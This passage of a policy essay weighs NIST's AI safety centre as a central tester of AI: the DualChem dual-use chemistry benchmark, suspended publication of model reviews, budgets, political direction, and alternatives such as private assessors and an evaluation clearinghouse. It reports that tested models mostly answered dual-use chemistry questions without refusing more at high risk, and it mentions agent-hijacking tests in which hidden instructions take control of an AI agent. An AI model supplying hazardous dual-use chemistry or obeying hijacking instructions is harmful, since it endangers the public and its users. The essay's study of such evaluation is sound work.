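One product of this work is DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre under a research agreement from February 2025. The questions are about "dual-use" chemistry, which can serve good or bad purposes, such as how to make a compound that could be either a useful material or a harmful one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were right about half the time, with the best at roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as dual-use. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

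Scale's research lead says the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. DualChem measures this only indirectly, because it scores models' answers rather than comparing how novices perform a task with and without AI. Dangerous knowledge is still a reasonable subject for a central test, but the benefits agency can learn almost nothing about its letters from DualChem.

### Limits on publication

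An institution can benefit from central tests only if it can see the results. On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of models while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's report.

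The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

The centre still publishes some of its work. Since June, NIST has released assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, guidance on incidents, and the draft on uplift. Assessments of American models are missing, though most US institutions are likely to buy those models. In 2024, by contrast, the AI Safety Institute published the results of tests that it and its UK counterpart had run on an American model before the model's release.

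The executive order, EO 14409 of 2 June, gives much of the work on cyber capabilities to agencies outside NIST. According to Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency will develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director will decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd supports the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, because open findings help other researchers.

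The wider testing framework is also secret. The White House completed it in August but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model can break into a power grid would help attackers. But the government could say publicly which version it tested, what kinds of risk it covered and whether the developer fixed the faults. Without that information, the benefits agency has to rely on the developer's account of dangers the agency can't test for itself.

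### The case for NIST

The argument for giving NIST the lead in testing AI where institutions use it has four premises:

1. NIST has the expertise to measure AI systems.
2. It is neutral, because it neither sells AI nor regulates it.
3. It can bring together developers, buyers and researchers.
4. Institutions acting alone would build too few good tests.

Therefore, NIST should lead this work.

#### Expertise, staff and money

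The centre has a strong technical reputation. When Elizabeth Kelly left as director in February 2025, she said that no other group in the US government could match its skill (Fortune, 2025). She was praising her own former staff, but Transformer also reports that many people consider the centre's technical talent among the best in Washington.

NIST's expertise is in measurement and in the dangers of advanced models. Its staff is small and doesn't know how a benefits office works. The Associated Press puts the budget of NIST's AI centre at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer also says the UK institute has more than three times as many staff.

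Suppose a careful trial in one workflow costs $500,000. The centre's $10 million would pay for 20 trials a year and leave nothing for its national security work. USAi alone has more than 25 agencies, and each has many workflows.

Frequent changes of leadership make long projects harder. In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the centre's acting director since then (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

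Congress has considered giving the centre more money and a firmer legal basis. Transformer describes two proposals as they stood in July:

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stage in July 2026 | Before the House science committee | Draft, not yet introduced |
| Funding for the centre | $20 million | $100 million |
| Legal status | Writes its current duties into law | Moves it out of NIST, within the Commerce Department |
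| Other provisions | A study of whether to move it and give it more powers | Has the centre license independent organisations to audit models |

The Associated Press still gave the budget as $10 million in November. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks the extra $10 million in the smaller bill would mostly help the centre do its present work slightly better. As Transformer describes them, neither proposal sets money aside for testing AI in institutions' workflows.

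#### Neutrality and political direction

NIST has no product to sell, so it has less reason than a supplier to choose a flattering test. It also can't fine anybody, which makes developers more willing to reveal faults. However, NIST is part of the executive branch, and the administration sets many of its priorities.

In the Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, its main voluntary guide to AI risks. The plan also called for research on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. CAISI's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards. When GSA and CAISI announced their agreement, FedScoop noted that the administration had sought more control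 over AI outputs that conflict with its policies.

All government agencies take direction from elected leaders, and choosing what to test is different from changing a result. The Associated Press reports fears that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings, but it cites no case in which they altered one. Choosing what to test and publish can still mislead buyers. If NIST publishes faults only in Chinese models, buyers may think American models have few, even if every published result is correct.

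How much politics matters depends on NIST's role. Politics is unlikely to affect NIST's formula for a confidence interval, which anyone with a statistics textbook can check. Outsiders can't check a sealed or classified test as easily. NIST can reduce this problem by publishing its methods, as it did when it released the code for its tests of agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions take control of an AI agent.

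#### Convening without enforcement

NIST can get more people to contribute advice than a single hospital or benefits agency could. More than 290 organisations belong to its AI consortium, and it received about 400 responses to a request for information on the security of AI agents.

Transformer says that federal agencies and AI companies have no legal duty to listen to CAISI. It reports that the centre appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models just before the government restricted access to that model in 2026, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

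Buyers can partly make up for NIST's lack of enforcement power by requiring suppliers to use its methods. For example, GSA could refuse to offer a model on USAi unless the supplier reported results using NIST's method. NIST would not need new powers and could keep the trust of companies that take part voluntarily. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so this approach works best for large buyers. A small county office has little bargaining power unless it can buy through a larger agency.

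#### Tests that nobody would build alone

Suppose it costs $200,000 to build a good test of how well AI reads scanned benefit letters, and each of 50 agencies would save $10,000 by using it. Together they would save $500,000, so the test is worth building. But no agency would spend $200,000 to save $10,000, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay. Economists call this a public good problem, and it is a standard reason for government to provide a good.

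At these figures, the test has to suit at least 20 of the 50 agencies to cover its cost. If 35 of them have letters so different that the test doesn't help them, the other 15 save $150,000 in total, which is less than the cost.

The public good argument is strongest for work that many institutions can reuse. Almost all of them could use a statistical method or a manual for trials. Fewer could use a set of scanned letters, and a trial of one agency's software and caseworkers may be of little use to other agencies. NIST's distance from the institutions' work therefore matters least when it develops methods and most when it runs tests.

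### The alternatives

| Who checks the AI | What they can enforce | Knowledge of the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, under the White House budget office's rules | Can refuse or stop their own systems | Usually good | They judge their own purchases |
| Sector regulators, such as the FDA | Can keep some products off the market | Good for the sector, limited for each site | Most office work has no such regulator |
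| Private assessors | Only what a contract allows | Varies | They depend on whoever pays them |
| The proposed clearinghouse | Conditions on the auditors it accredits | Mainly of models | Developers could stay out |

In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office required federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. The rules apply to AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and the tests must reflect the real-world results the agency expects. This puts the duty on the people closest to the work. But managers who have announced a new system may not want to find out that it fails, and the memorandum doesn't cover state agencies or private hospitals. Agencies would also need to know how to run a good test, and NIST's guidance could help with that.

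**Sector regulators.** Unlike NIST, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence before a company sells a drug or a higher-risk medical device, including some software. But it mostly judges a product for a stated use rather than how each hospital uses it. The share of alarms from Epic's sepsis model that were correct varied twofold among four health systems, and a hospital could not learn from a single approval where in that range it would fall. No federal regulator approves software for drafting benefit letters.

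Specialist private assessors can grow with demand and learn a client's work in detail, as they did in Singapore's pilot. But a developer can choose an assessor who is likely to be lenient. Even among equally careful firms, a developer can gain by choosing which result to publish. Suppose each firm has a 10% chance of passing a product that should fail. If a neutral body picks one firm at random, the product's chance of passing stays at 10%. If the developer can quietly hire three and publish the best result, the chance rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³), assuming the firms make their mistakes independently.

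**A clearinghouse.** In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse to address this problem. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. They compare this with crash tests for cars, approval of new drugs, and audits of public companies' accounts.

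Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics, so private auditors should do the technical work under government oversight. This limits political influence over individual results, but a government could still influence which auditors get accredited. Because the audits would be voluntary, companies with the most to hide could decline them unless buyers insisted. The plan mainly covers developers' models, so the benefits agency would still have to test its own system.

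*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), another memo from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises EO 14409 for letting the NSA both set the standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decide which models meet it. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would have the smaller role of publishing criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to advanced models.

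### How to divide the work

NIST and these alternatives could take different roles rather than compete. NIST is best suited to developing methods and writing guidance. This work costs less than running trials, outsiders can check it, and institutions can adapt it without NIST having to know every workplace. On a limited budget, NIST would probably help more institutions by finishing its guidance on uplift and on designing evaluations than by running a few trials of its own.

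NIST is also well suited to keeping sealed test data for a task, if enough institutions share that task. Reading poor-quality scans is a good candidate because courts, hospitals and insurers all have them. NIST could ask several institutions to supply data for the same task and publish a score for each source, so that buyers could see whether the same model does best on all of them.

A central body should test for dangers that a model poses wherever it is used, because having every bank run its own chemical weapons evaluation would be wasteful and risky. CAISI has the skills and the agreements with developers to do this, though its findings would be more useful to buyers if it could publish them for American models too. Institutions should use NIST's methods to run their own tests for letters, summaries and other everyday work, with an outside assessor where the stakes are high.

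Of the possible roles, certification suits NIST least. NIST would need far more staff, and companies might become less open with it if its decisions could reduce their sales. If certification becomes worthwhile for some uses, NIST could assess the testing laboratories and leave the certification decision to a regulator, as it does with voting machines.

The USAi agreement could change this assessment. If CAISI's successor and GSA publish a trial in one agency's workflow, and other agencies find that the results hold for them too, NIST would have good reason to run more such trials itself. If the results differ widely between agencies, NIST would do better to help each agency run its own trials.
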